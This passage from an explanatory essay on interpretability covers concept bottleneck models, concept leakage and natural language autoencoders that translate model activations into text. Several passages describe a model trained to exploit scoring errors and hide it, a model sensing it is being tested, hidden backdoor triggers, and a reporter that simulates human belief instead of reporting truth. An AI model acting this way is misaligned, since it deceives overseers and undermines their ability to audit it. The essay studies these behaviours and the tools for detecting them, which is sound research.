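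The concepts also describe only the final hidden state, so the 32 layers before it can compute with any variables that training favours. This probably helps to limit the loss of capability, because the earlier layers can deal with awkward coordinates before the linear readout. If a task depends on inner/outer, those layers can compute it and pass it on as a discovered concept or in the residual. Forcing a model to use human concepts at every step of its reasoning could reduce capability much more.

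Shani (2026) supports building concepts into language models, but cautions in *From Found to Designed* that if designers fix the concepts too early, a model may merge distinctions it would otherwise have learned from experience. Shani considers it an open question whether larger scale or further training would solve this problem.

### When human structure improves performance

Human concepts can also save a model from having to learn everything from the final answers. In the X-ray task, a concept bottleneck model trained on about a quarter of the data did as well as an ordinary network trained on all of it. Koh and colleagues analysed a simple linear case to explain when this might happen. Suppose an input has d numbers, and the outcome depends on them only through k concepts. With plenty of data, the bottleneck's avoidable error, divided by that of a model trained without concepts, is at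 most

((k/d) × outcome noise + concept noise) / (outcome noise + concept noise)

where noise means variance. With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs, an outcome noise of 1 and a concept noise of 0.1, the ratio is 0.1, so the concepts remove at least 90% of the avoidable error. If the concept noise is 10 instead, the ratio is 0.91 and the guaranteed benefit almost disappears. The analysis assumes that the concepts leave out nothing relevant, so it describes the best case for a bottleneck.

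Concepts can also make a model rely less on misleading cues. Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, giving each species one type of background in training and a different type in the test. The ordinary network misidentified 63% of the test birds, and the jointly trained bottleneck misidentified 48%. Many species share an attribute such as black wings, so each attribute appeared against many backgrounds in training, and the bottleneck was less likely to associate it with any one of them. The researchers caution that an arbitrary set of concepts would not necessarily have this benefit.

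Human judgements can help even without named concepts. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, started from an existing data set in which people picked the odd one out of three pictures. They adjusted a large vision model to imitate these choices and how uncertain people were about them. They then used the adjusted model to generate judgements for a much larger set of pictures, and trained several other vision models on those judgements.

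The original models were good at recognising close relatives, such as breeds of dog, but poor at broad distinctions. One placed lizards near plants and fruit, apparently because of their similar textures, colours or backgrounds. After retraining, it placed them near other animals. The researchers collected new judgements from 473 people. On sets of three pictures from broadly different categories, the original models agreed with the majority choice 36–57% of the time. The retrained models agreed with it 66–69% of the time, compared with 62% for a typical participant.

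The retrained models also did better on practical tasks. When they learned new categories from a single example of each, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 cases. Accuracy on pictures that vision models tend to misclassify rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that human judgements contain errors and may vary between cultures, so matching them perfectly may not be desirable. Their method also doesn't account for context, although people may judge the same pictures differently for different purposes.

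This result supports using human knowledge in training, but it does not favour any particular factorization. The method trains models on similarities between pictures, and different coordinates can give the same similarities, as with the rotated factors of the discs. The models learned to group animals together without having to reserve a variable for "animal".

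## Do enforced concepts make a model's internals more honest?

A designer who reserves variables for named concepts, and accepts some loss of accuracy to do so, wants to be able to trust the names. In this narrow sense, an internal variable is honest if its label correctly describes the information it carries and its effect on the output. This is separate from whether the model tells the truth. Accurate labels don't guarantee true answers, and a chatbot could give only true answers even if its variables are badly mislabelled.

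### Shape, size and position

Marconato and colleagues illustrate the problem with dSprites, a set of images that each show one white shape on a black background. An encoder learns to represent shape and size from labelled images in which the shape is always in the centre. The researchers then freeze the encoder and show it shapes near the top-right or bottom-left corner. A classifier has to tell the two corners apart using only the encoder's shape and size variables. The right answer depends entirely on position, so the classifier should perform at chance, but it performs better.

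This is called concept leakage, which means that the variables carry information beyond the concepts they are named after. Here, position never varied during training, so the encoder was never trained to ignore it. Leakage also occurs when the test images resemble the training images. Cats and dogs both have fur and tails, yet a model whose only concepts are "fur" and "tail" can learn to tell them apart. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that raises its score for the correct answer, "male", by encoding a basketball team's name in its variable for "young".

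Marconato and colleagues measure leakage by how much better the best possible classifier does with the variables than without them. The improvement can't exceed the information the left-out factors carry about the answer, which is one bit in the corner task if both corners are equally common. They also prove that variables that meet the no-mixing condition for transferring names can't leak.

### Perfect accuracy with hidden content

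Researchers usually check a concept variable by its accuracy, for example whether its activation is above 0.5 when the concept is present. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) explains that training rewards a variable for carrying all the information about its concept, but does not stop it from carrying other information. In the worst case, a single variable could encode the entire input and still pass the accuracy check.

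The set {0, 1, 2, 3} shows how content can hide. With only small/large and even/odd, a linear readout failed to sort the numbers into inner and outer, but it can succeed if the concept variables may take any value between 0 and 1. Suppose it answers "outer" whenever the "odd" activation exceeds the "large" activation by more than 0.3:

| Number | "Large" activation | "Odd" activation | Odd minus large | Answer | Answer with true concept values |
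|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | outer | inner (wrong) |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | inner | outer (wrong) |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | inner | inner |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | outer | inner (wrong) |

Both concepts and the answers are 100% accurate. But if a person replaces each activation with the concept's true value, 0 or 1, three of the four answers become wrong, because the readout depended on the activations' exact decimal values.

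In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks. Two of their models learned to classify synthetic three-dimensional scenes and differed only in how heavily training weighted the concept labels. Both predicted the concepts and the final answer almost perfectly. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model lost no accuracy, but the other scored 67 percentage points below a readout trained on the true concepts.

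### Measuring leakage

Mutual information, written I(a; b), is the number of bits by which knowing a reduces uncertainty about b. H(b) is the uncertainty about b to begin with. For a true concept c, its predicted value ĉ and the answer y, Parisini and colleagues define the leakage score as

(I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)) / H(y)

or zero if this is negative. In the example above, knowing that a number is large reveals nothing about whether it is inner or outer, but the "large" activation has a different value for each number and reveals the answer completely. The score is therefore 1, the maximum. A similar score measures how much more the predicted concepts reveal about each other than the true ones do, and it is also 1 here.

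*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) measures how much all the predicted concepts together reveal about the answer beyond what all the true concepts reveal, or I(y; ĉ | c). In the example this is zero, because small/large and even/odd already identify the number. The measure detects information that the vocabulary lacks, but not information that the vocabulary contains and the model has stored under the wrong concept.

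Across eight data sets, Parisini and colleagues' first score correlated at 0.49 to 0.84 with the accuracy that models lost when the researchers substituted the true concepts. But a low score is not enough to make a model's internals honest. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports scores of 0.05 to 0.11 for three designs and 0.002 for a fourth, from one training run each. The fourth scored so low because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. Its concept variables may carry only what their names describe, but a reader would wrongly assume that the model bases its answer on them.

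### Causes and extent

Parisini and colleagues varied the design of their models to find what causes leakage:

- *Weak concept supervision.* Giving the concept labels more weight in training reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and too much weight often made training fail.
- *Variables with too much room.* When the true concepts were yes-or-no, variables that could take any value leaked more than probabilities between 0 and 1.
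- *Missing concepts.* Removing concepts that the task needed increased leakage in 14 of 15 types of model.
- *A readout that is too simple.* Using a linear readout for a nonlinear task increased leakage in seven of nine types of model.

When the chosen concepts leave out information or are awkward coordinates, a strict bottleneck loses accuracy, while a looser one can stay highly accurate but end up with wrong labels.

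*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. One of its data sets has 158 classes but only 40 concepts, which describe parts of objects. A classifier given the true concepts identifies the right class only about 12% of the time. Bottleneck models with graded concept variables reached 71–75%, close to an ordinary network's 77%, and their concept accuracy was 98–99%. Most of their success must have come from information outside the concepts. "Hard" models, which pass on only a yes or no for each concept, showed almost no leakage but identified the right class only 9–10% of the time.

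The same study tested whether concept predictions depend on the right part of the image. On this data set, only 11–23% of the evidence for a part fell within that part, depending on the model and the method of tracing evidence. The study also tested the models on synthetic pictures of birds with one attribute swapped for another, and they detected the new attribute only 28–34% of the time. Alshami and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised which attributes go with each species. If so, a variable labelled "black wings" partly means "belongs to a species with black wings".

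### Exact effects under misleading names

Madsen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is causally faithful if its variables are part of the computation and it correctly predicts the effects of changing them, within the range of changes covered in training. It is semantically faithful if its descriptions are accurate and the named variables account for enough of the output. An explanation can remain causally faithful even when leakage makes it semantically unfaithful.

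Suppose a model's "sports" variable also carries information about gender and adds 2 points to the score of the word "he". Switching it off lowers that score by exactly 2, as the explanation predicts. But a reader would conclude that the topic of sport led the model to write "he", when the actual cause was the hidden gender information. Someone who turned the variable down to make the model write less about sport might also change its pronouns without knowing why.

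A forum post about Guide Labs' announcement of Steerling-8B raised the concern that training the model's variables to match labels could make it look interpretable even if the labelled concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. Steerling's scores are sums that include the concept contributions, so changing an active concept generally does change the output, although the residual could still dominate it. The more serious concern is about what the variables mean. A variable trained to match a label can also carry other information, so a label that describes a group of texts well can still be an incomplete description of the variable the model learns.

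### The argument against a poor vocabulary

One can argue from these results that forcing a poor vocabulary on a capable model encourages mislabelled content:

1. The concepts lack information that the task needs, or hold it in a form that the readout can't use.
2. Training rewards accuracy on the task, so it favours any route by which that information can reach the output.
3. The concept variables have room for more than their concepts.
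4. Training on concept labels tolerates the extra content as long as each variable still predicts its own concept.
5. More capable networks are better at finding and using such hidden encodings.
6. Information that the task needs therefore ends up in variables whose names don't mention it.

In a medical example from Parisini and colleagues, a model recommends cancer treatment using concepts that doctors can read from a local biopsy, such as the tumour's grade (how aggressive it looks). The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of these concepts covers. The model may learn to encode signs of spread in its variable for grade. A doctor who corrects the grade then also changes the model's hidden estimate of spread, which may change the recommendation for no medical reason.

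For bottleneck models, the experiments support the first four premises well but the fifth less so. Comparing models with different concept labels or readouts does not show what happens when only the network's ability changes. Madsen and colleagues found that, with more compute, their models predicted concepts more accurately and separated known concepts from discovered ones more cleanly. But those models could also send information through discovered concepts and a residual, so the finding doesn't show what a stronger model would do with a closed vocabulary.

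### Giving the missing information its own place

The most direct reply to the third premise is that the information doesn't have to go into the concept variables, because a residual can carry it separately. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that leakage is benign if the model keeps the extra information apart from the part of the representation that a person changes when correcting a concept. Barbiero and colleagues take a similar view of controlled leakage about the task, but consider leakage between concepts always undesirable.

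Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on bird photographs with an incomplete set of 22 concepts. A model with 500 additional unlabelled variables identified 73% of the birds, compared with 48% for a model designed not to leak. Both predicted the concepts almost equally well. Adding so many unlabelled variables would by itself make a model nearly unresponsive to corrections of its concepts, so the training also penalized mistakes the model made when given the true values of all its concepts. With this penalty, correcting the concepts improved the model's predictions.

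The two models also used the concepts in similar ways. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights in each model, and on average 4.3 were the same. Two runs of the non-leaky model shared 4.5. Without the extra penalty, the overlap with the non-leaky model was 2.0.

A residual makes the explanation openly incomplete. In this experiment, much of the gain from 48% to 73% came from unnamed variables, so a reader knows that something is missing but not what. Parisini and colleagues warn that, in high-risk uses, a model may come to rely on a residual so heavily that it bypasses the concepts.

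Discovered concepts divide the remainder into parts that people can inspect and try to name. But people choose the names after training and may get them wrong, which is the problem that fixed concepts were meant to solve. Alshami and colleagues examined five models that discover their own visual concepts. The image regions that activated a concept often had little in common, especially when the concept was a small part of an object.

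### Penalties and tests

Almudévar and colleagues challenge the fourth premise. Their training pulls each variable towards a fixed value for each state of its concept, such as 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and penalizes any deviation from that value. This also discourages the variable from representing gradations that the labels don't record, such as how ripe an apple is when annotators mark apples only as ripe or unripe.

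The penalty may also fail to stop extra information from passing through the channel. In Alshami and colleagues' tests, a model with this penalty still identified 72% of the 158 classes, far more than the true concepts allow. Its concept accuracy on bird photographs was 72%, compared with 95–96% for the other designs.

Steerling-8B's training instead penalizes correlation between the known and discovered parts of the hidden state. This discourages duplication, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. For instance, a number drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1 is uncorrelated with its square, even though it determines the square completely. A strong penalty could also separate things that belong together.

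Correcting a model's concepts and checking whether its predictions improve can test for leakage without assuming where the leaked information is stored. According to Parisini and colleagues, a model whose predictions get worse has certainly leaked, but improvement doesn't rule leakage out. Their main example is the concept embedding model, which computes two lists of numbers from the image for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent". Correcting the concept only selects one of the lists, and both can contain any other information from the image. These models' predictions often improve after corrections, yet removing up to 90% of the bird concepts from training left their accuracy essentially unchanged.

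Espinosa Zarlenga's method trains a model on the same kind of correction that the test applies, which somewhat weakens the evidence. A good result shows that people can steer the model, but reveals less about what information its variables carry. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that critics have not defined a measure of interpretability on which such a model does worse. The paper does not dispute that leakage may make corrections unreliable when conditions change, or help a model exploit misleading cues.

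### Translating or predicting a person's judgement

A variable can also have the wrong meaning without carrying extra information. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, describes a version of this problem. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's cameras will show. A thief might take the diamond and tamper with a camera so that the picture stays the same. The AI's internal model may represent the theft, although a person watching the screen would see nothing wrong.

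To find out what the AI represents, its developers train a second component, called a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People provide the correct answers for training, in cases where they are confident of them. Two very different reporters would do equally well:

| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond present, camera working | yes | yes |
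| Diamond visibly gone | no | no |
| Diamond gone, camera shows a false picture | no | yes |

The direct translator converts the AI's representation of the diamond into an answer. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the screen. Their answers differ only in the third row, where people would give the wrong label or leave the case out of training. Better sensors and more careful experts would help with some of these cases, but training could then produce a reporter that simulates the better-informed experts.

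It is uncertain whether training would produce a reporter that translates the AI's concepts or one that simulates a human. Translation may be simpler, because it does not require a model of human reasoning. But translation could be complicated if the AI's concepts differ greatly from a person's, and an AI that predicts people well may already contain most of a simulator. Christiano and colleagues considered several remedies, such as favouring simpler or faster reporters, and for each they described a possible case in which it would fail. They were looking for a method that works even in the worst case, so these counterexamples don't show that human simulators are likely in practice.

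A concept variable trained on human labels is ambiguous in the same way. A variable named "diamond present" could track the diamond or a person's belief about it. If it tracks the belief, it can match every label, and information-based leakage scores that use those labels as the truth may not detect the problem. Corrections don't help when the belief is false, because the person making them shares it. Steerling-8B's labels come from an automated annotator, so a variable named "sarcasm" might track what that annotator tends to mark as sarcastic.

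Forcing the output to depend on such a variable does not make the variable track the diamond, but it does mean that training penalises the mistake. If the AI must also predict whether the owner will be able to sell the diamond next week, a variable that follows the false picture will lead to wrong predictions. Training then favours representing the theft somewhere else, such as in the residual or in a variable with an unrelated name.

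## Can people learn the model's concepts instead?

A designer can also let training choose a model's variables and then help people understand the result. People might learn a new word for one of the model's concepts, study examples of it, trace it through a network simple enough to follow, or read a translation of it. These approaches take very different amounts of effort, and mistakes are easier to notice in some than in others.

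### Coining new words

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts from the premise that people and machines have different concepts. It proposes coining words for human concepts that machines should learn and for machine concepts that people should learn. A good new word is general enough to reuse in many contexts but specific enough to convey something precise.

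A language model stores each word in its vocabulary as a list of numbers, called an embedding. To add a word, researchers create one more embedding and freeze the rest of the model. They collect prompts that contain the new word, with responses that fit the concept and others that don't. They adjust the new embedding until the model favours the fitting responses. Since nothing else changes, the model behaves as before when the word is absent.

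Hewitt and colleagues trained several words, including one that lets a user control the length of a response and one that makes the model's responses more varied. People already have both concepts and can check the results by counting words or comparing answers. The demonstrations therefore show that people can teach a model a word, but not that they can learn an unfamiliar concept from a model.

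Later in 2025, in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt and other colleagues asked models to define the words they had learned. One model defined a word trained on incorrect answers as, roughly, a lack of complete, coherent or meaningful answers. Someone who relied on this definition might not expect an answer that is fluent, complete and wrong.

The researchers tested each definition by substituting it for the new word in the prompt and measuring whether the model behaved the same way. This test can reveal definitions that don't work on the model, but a definition that passes can still mislead a person. They found expressions that seem unrelated to a concept but have much the same effect on the model as the word for it.

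Each new word adds only one embedding, so a model could learn a great many. Finding examples to train them on is harder, because someone must recognise a concept to collect examples of it. Researchers could instead use the model's own judgements, for instance by training a word on the answers the model rates most highly. People could then study how the model uses the word, though each person would still have to learn each word.

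### Teaching chess to grandmasters

The best-known attempt to teach people a machine's concepts used AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind that learned by playing against itself. Lisa Schut and colleagues describe the attempt in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, released in 2023 and published in a journal in 2025.

AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. The researchers compared its activations along the continuation it preferred with those along continuations it rejected. They then looked for a direction v, with as few nonzero numbers as possible, such that

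v · (activations on the preferred line) > v · (activations on the rejected line)

A direction that satisfies this for many pairs may represent a reason to prefer one plan to another, and nobody has to name that reason in advance.

Many such directions would be useless to a chess player, so the researchers filtered them in two ways. To test whether a concept could be taught, they picked positions that strongly expressed it and trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero to copy the final version's moves in them. They kept the concept if this training helped the weaker version in other positions that expressed it. To test whether a concept was new, they checked whether patterns of activation from AlphaZero's own games explained it better than patterns from human games.

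Four leading grandmasters first chose moves in a set of positions without help, then saw AlphaZero's moves in those positions, and finally tried new positions that involved the same concepts. All four matched AlphaZero's choices more often in the last stage than in the first.

This is evidence that a concept can pass from a machine to a person through examples alone. But four people are too few to estimate how large the effect usually is. The study also had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the puzzles. The scores measured agreement with AlphaZero, so they don't show whether the players won more games afterwards.

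Elite chess players are also a favourable case. They already shared the board, the rules and the goal with AlphaZero, and had spent most of their lives learning to recognise patterns in chess positions. A novice might learn nothing from the same examples. Chess teachers can also produce as many new positions as they need, and a strong program can check every answer. Few people have comparable expertise in the subjects a language model covers, and answers in those subjects are often harder to check.

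Testing players on new positions would reveal whether they had badly misunderstood a concept. But a player could still pick AlphaZero's move for a different reason, and the test would miss this if both reasons led to the same move in every position tested. The grandmasters received no verbal explanation to compare with their own.

Learning from examples is also slow. If each concept took an hour to learn, one person would need about 17 years of full-time work to learn Steerling-8B's library of known concepts. A team of specialists could share the work, but then no one would understand the whole model.

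### Making the wiring simple enough to trace

Nearly all the weights in OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers are zero, so each neuron has few connections for a researcher to trace. The researcher can work out what a neuron does from what feeds into it and what it affects.

The circuit that matches quotation marks uses five channels of the model's internal state, two neurons in an early layer, and one attention operation in a later layer. The neurons produce the two signals described earlier, one for whether something is a quotation mark and one for which kind it is. Attention copies information from one position in the text to another. Here it uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where the model outputs the matching mark.

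The researchers found each circuit by removing as many parts of the model as they could while keeping its performance on the task above a fixed level, and then named the parts that remained. A wrong name is easier to notice here than in the chess study because the wiring implies testable predictions, as it did for the "list depth" channel.

The OpenAI team estimated that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an ordinary model of similar ability. At a fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits simpler but the model less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off.

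The team therefore also tried connecting a sparse model to an existing dense one. They trained maps between the two models' activations at each layer, so that a researcher could change a readable variable in the sparse model and transfer the change to the dense model. This avoids replacing the dense model, but the sparse model may misrepresent it, so researchers have to check that each change has the predicted effect on the dense model.

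In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata doubts that researchers need to impose sparsity. The essay, which the interpretability company Goodfire published as a working hypothesis, argues that researchers misread some of the main evidence for the superposition hypothesis. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image model, were easy to interpret. According to Cammarata, ordinary improvements in architecture raised the share of interpretable neurons to 99–100% without changing the model's size or training data. Cammarata also reports that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

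If this is right, people could study a capable model's own neurons without the drawbacks of sparsity. They would still need to test the descriptions of those neurons by intervention. The model would also have far too many neurons for anyone to learn, so people would depend on other AI systems to read most of the descriptions and select what matters.

### Translating activations into text

Readers have the least to learn when a model's activations are translated into ordinary language. *LatentQA* trains a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. Researchers also call such a model an activation oracle, which *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes as a lightly retrained copy of the model it reads. To train one, researchers need examples where they already know what the activations represent. An oracle can also guess a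 plausible answer from the question itself, such as when it is asked whether a model thinks the user is Russian.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a method at Anthropic that needs neither questions nor known answers. It uses two adapted copies of the model. The first, called the verbalizer, receives the activation h from one layer at one position in the text, and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to reproduce h. Training adjusts both to minimize the average of

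‖h − R(V(h))‖²

where V(h) is the verbalizer's description and R turns a description back into an activation. In the three Claude models that the researchers tested, the reconstructions captured 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

Unaltered copies of the model could not do this, and the verbalizer wrote nonsense, so the researchers began with supervised training. They asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would have to be "thinking about" at the end of various snippets of text. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these guesses from the activations and the reconstructor to do the reverse, which captured 30–40% of the variance. A verbalizer therefore starts by imitating plausible guesses, much like the human simulator in the diamond example. Later training rewards it for including whatever else helps the reconstructor.

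The descriptions have helped researchers find causes of a model's behavior that they could then confirm. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to prompts written in English. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, even before anything in the prompt suggested it. The researchers therefore suspected that the training data contained prompts that had been translated into English without their responses. They searched the data and found such examples.

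Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also had an automated auditor examine a model that other researchers had trained to exploit errors in the system scoring its answers, and to hide this. The model had dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors without access to the training data found the motive these habits shared 12–15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% of the time with other tools. Descriptions from a later layer mentioned individual habits but not the motive.

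### What a good reconstruction proves

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a successful reconstruction shows only that a description identifies an activation, not that the description is true. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "mouse" whenever the model was planning to write "rabbit", and vice versa. A reconstructor trained with it would learn the same swap, and the reconstructions would be just as accurate. This resembles the problem with the discs, where a matching decoder compensated for the rotated factors.

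The initial training and a penalty for drifting from the initial writing style both make such a swap less likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the verbalizer does not seem to rely on exact wording. However, these tests could miss a consistent swap of two words, because a faithful French translation would preserve it.

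Intervening on the model is a stronger test. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the verbalizer's descriptions suggested that it planned to end the second line with "rabbit". The researchers edited a description to mention a mouse instead, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model stopped using "rabbit" and ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. If the verbalizer had swapped the words "rabbit" and "mouse", this edit should not have led the model to write "mouse".

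An intervention can confirm that a description is roughly right without settling exactly what the activation represents. In one analysis, the descriptions suggested that Claude thought it was being tested on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic generally made such descriptions less common, and strengthening the model's representation of being tested made them more common. Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation would respond the same way if it represented only that the prompt looked artificial.

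### False claims

The descriptions often contain false details. In one test, the description of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text never mentioned. Claims about a text's general theme are right more often than claims about names or quotations. True claims are also more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring positions, and deleting them usually harms the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But these signs are only rough guides, and researchers could check them only for claims about the text, because they have no transcript of a model's reasoning to compare with claims about what it was thinking.

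Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of false claims by adding a short final training stage in which another language model rewarded true statements about the text and penalized false ones. When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged.

They also tested whether descriptions contain things that a model represents but can't report. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to infer a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, or an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better than Qwen from the text alone, so the descriptions may add little when a stronger reader is available, which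 is never the case for the most capable model.

More training did not always make the descriptions more useful. Over the first 100 of 500 training steps, they improved on every test, but after that the results diverged:

| What the description should reveal | Change after the first 100 steps |
|---|---|
| A secret word that a model was trained to hide | improved for most of training |
| A concept that researchers added to the activations | improved for most of training |
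| A technique for solving a maths problem without written working | got worse |
| The period in which a book was written | got worse |
| A blogger's age group | little change |
| Whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer | little change |

The reconstructions kept improving, which supports Šekrst and Geld's distinction. Bazzani and Mossing suggest the verbalizer may drop information useful to an auditor if other information improves the reconstruction more. For the hint test, they suggest the activations may contain little information about how the model would have answered without the hint.

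### Keeping up with a capable model

A description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of descriptions needed by averaging the activations over up to 256 neighbouring positions. At 256, the same transcript would need only about 40 descriptions. Averaging made secret words, which were mostly detectable at one point in the text, harder to find, but it made invented information easier to find as long as the averaged stretch was no longer than the invented passage.

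*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to reduce how much people must read by translating only the difference between a model's activations before and after further training. The method revealed the secret word for most of the models trained to hide one. It did not match the best alternatives on a harder task, detecting models that had become broadly misaligned.

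The J++ lens is a simpler tool for reading a model's internals. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) introduced it in *Circuits Updates* to show the intermediate concepts in a model's reasoning. It applies a single linear map at each layer and lists words from the model's vocabulary. It needs no long description, but it can suggest an unfamiliar concept only through existing words.

Longer descriptions are more flexible but still limited to existing language. If a model used a concept that nobody had a word for, the verbalizer might explain it at length, replace it with the nearest familiar idea, or leave it out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that some information may be impossible to verbalize. For example, a model may be unable to state the trigger for a hidden behaviour someone trained into it, even though other methods can detect the trigger in its activations. The 20–40% of variance that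 the reconstructions miss could include such information or be mostly unimportant detail.

Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to understand networks completely. More capable models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their written reasoning may reveal less about what they are doing. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitoring that inspects a model's activations directly.

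## Whose decomposition should designers enforce?

People can learn or translate only some of a model's concepts, so a designer who wants most of a model to be readable still has a reason to build in familiar ones, which someone then has to choose. Guide Labs chose concepts for Steerling-8B on an unusually large scale, and its account shows that this took many separate decisions.

### How Guide Labs built its library

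Madsen and colleagues call the system that produced the library Atlas. Its sample of documents was balanced across web pages, academic writing, mathematics, code and other categories. An open language model, Mistral Small 3.1, read each chunk of text and filled in a form with short tags it made up itself. The form for web pages had fields such as topic, purpose and tone, and the form for mathematics had fields such as type of problem and method of proof. The team chose this model mainly because it followed the format reliably, since an error rate of 1% would have spoiled about 440,000 of the 44 million chunks.

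The tagging produced about 500 million tags, of which 14 million were distinct. The team reduced them in four steps:

1. *Grouping.* A second model turned each tag into a list of 768 numbers, giving similar lists to tags with similar meanings. An algorithm then sorted the tags into 80,000 clusters. One might contain "missing pet", "missing pet incident" and "missing dog".
2. *Filtering.* The Mistral model scored how well the tags in each cluster belonged together, and the team discarded about 17,000 clusters.
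3. *Naming.* The same model read 50 to 100 tags from each remaining cluster and wrote a label of up to six words and a one-sentence description.
4. *Merging.* Software linked concepts with similar labels and descriptions, and a language model wrote a single new label for each linked group. After a few rounds, about 33,600 concepts remained.

The team also added about 126 labels from lists it drew up itself. Roughly 80 describe tone, 38 describe references to demographic groups, and 8 cover topics relevant to alignment. It then trained a small annotator on 2.3 million tagged chunks and used it to label the full corpus of about 11 billion.

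*Atlas* (Monson, Azim and Adebayo, 2025) shows how the reduction changes the tags on a passage about a Mesopotamian myth in which two suitors compete for the goddess Inanna. The tag "character-conflicts" became the concept "Interpersonal disputes", which is broader but still accurate. The tag "goddess-suitors" became "Divine Feminine Figures", which omits the suitors.

### What the human study measured

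To check the machine's names, Madsen and colleagues tested whether people recognise the concepts. They first listed the words most typical of each concept, using a measure called lift:

lift = (frequency of the word in text with the concept) / (frequency of the word in all text)

If "glacier" makes up one word in 500 in passages with a concept and one in 50,000 overall, for example, its lift is 100.

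In the first phase, nine people saw only these word lists, for 100 concepts from different subjects. They wrote their own names for the concepts and rated how coherent the lists were. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases, called 27% borderline, and rejected 17% as incoherent or noisy.

In the second phase, eight people rated how well different names fitted the lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where each name came from. The distractors were names of other concepts in the library, chosen for their similar subject or wording.

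| Source of the name | Average fit (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another participant | 3.50 |
| Concept with a similar label | 2.72 |
| Concept nearby in the subject classification | 2.08 |

The raters clearly preferred the machine's names to the distractors, and somewhat preferred them to human-written names. This is decent evidence that the naming step works, though the 34 concepts rated are only about 0.1% of the library. It isn't evidence that people would have divided the text the same way, because the raters only judged names for existing clusters. They weren't asked to sort passages themselves or compare this library with another.

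### How far people chose the concepts

People wrote most of the text, so the clusters largely follow distinctions that people make. Guide Labs' staff also chose the mix of documents, the forms, the number of clusters and the thresholds for filtering and merging. But language models wrote the tags and labels, and an algorithm set the cluster boundaries. The company nevertheless calls the labels "human-assigned" in a prompt that it uses to have a model check the finished concepts. "Human-readable" describes most of these concepts more accurately than "human-chosen".

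The data left several of these choices open. Coherence levelled off somewhere between 40,000 and 80,000 clusters, so a considerably coarser library might have scored about as well. Science accounts for 38% of the concepts. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the corpus rather than to an editorial choice, but giving mathematics and academic writing as much space as web pages was a kind of editorial choice.

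Guide Labs later ran an improved version of the system on a collection of educational web pages. The resulting library, which Monson (2026) describes in *The FineWeb Concept Atlas*, has 16,790 concepts, about half as many as the earlier one. Both the text and the method had changed, so we can't tell which caused the difference. Either way, the same company produced two usable libraries within a few months.

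### A vocabulary for each reader

A designer could instead start from the person who will read the explanations. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, define interpretability relative to a user who has a fixed vocabulary, a way of judging how well each word applies, and limited time. They require three things of a model that such a user can interpret:

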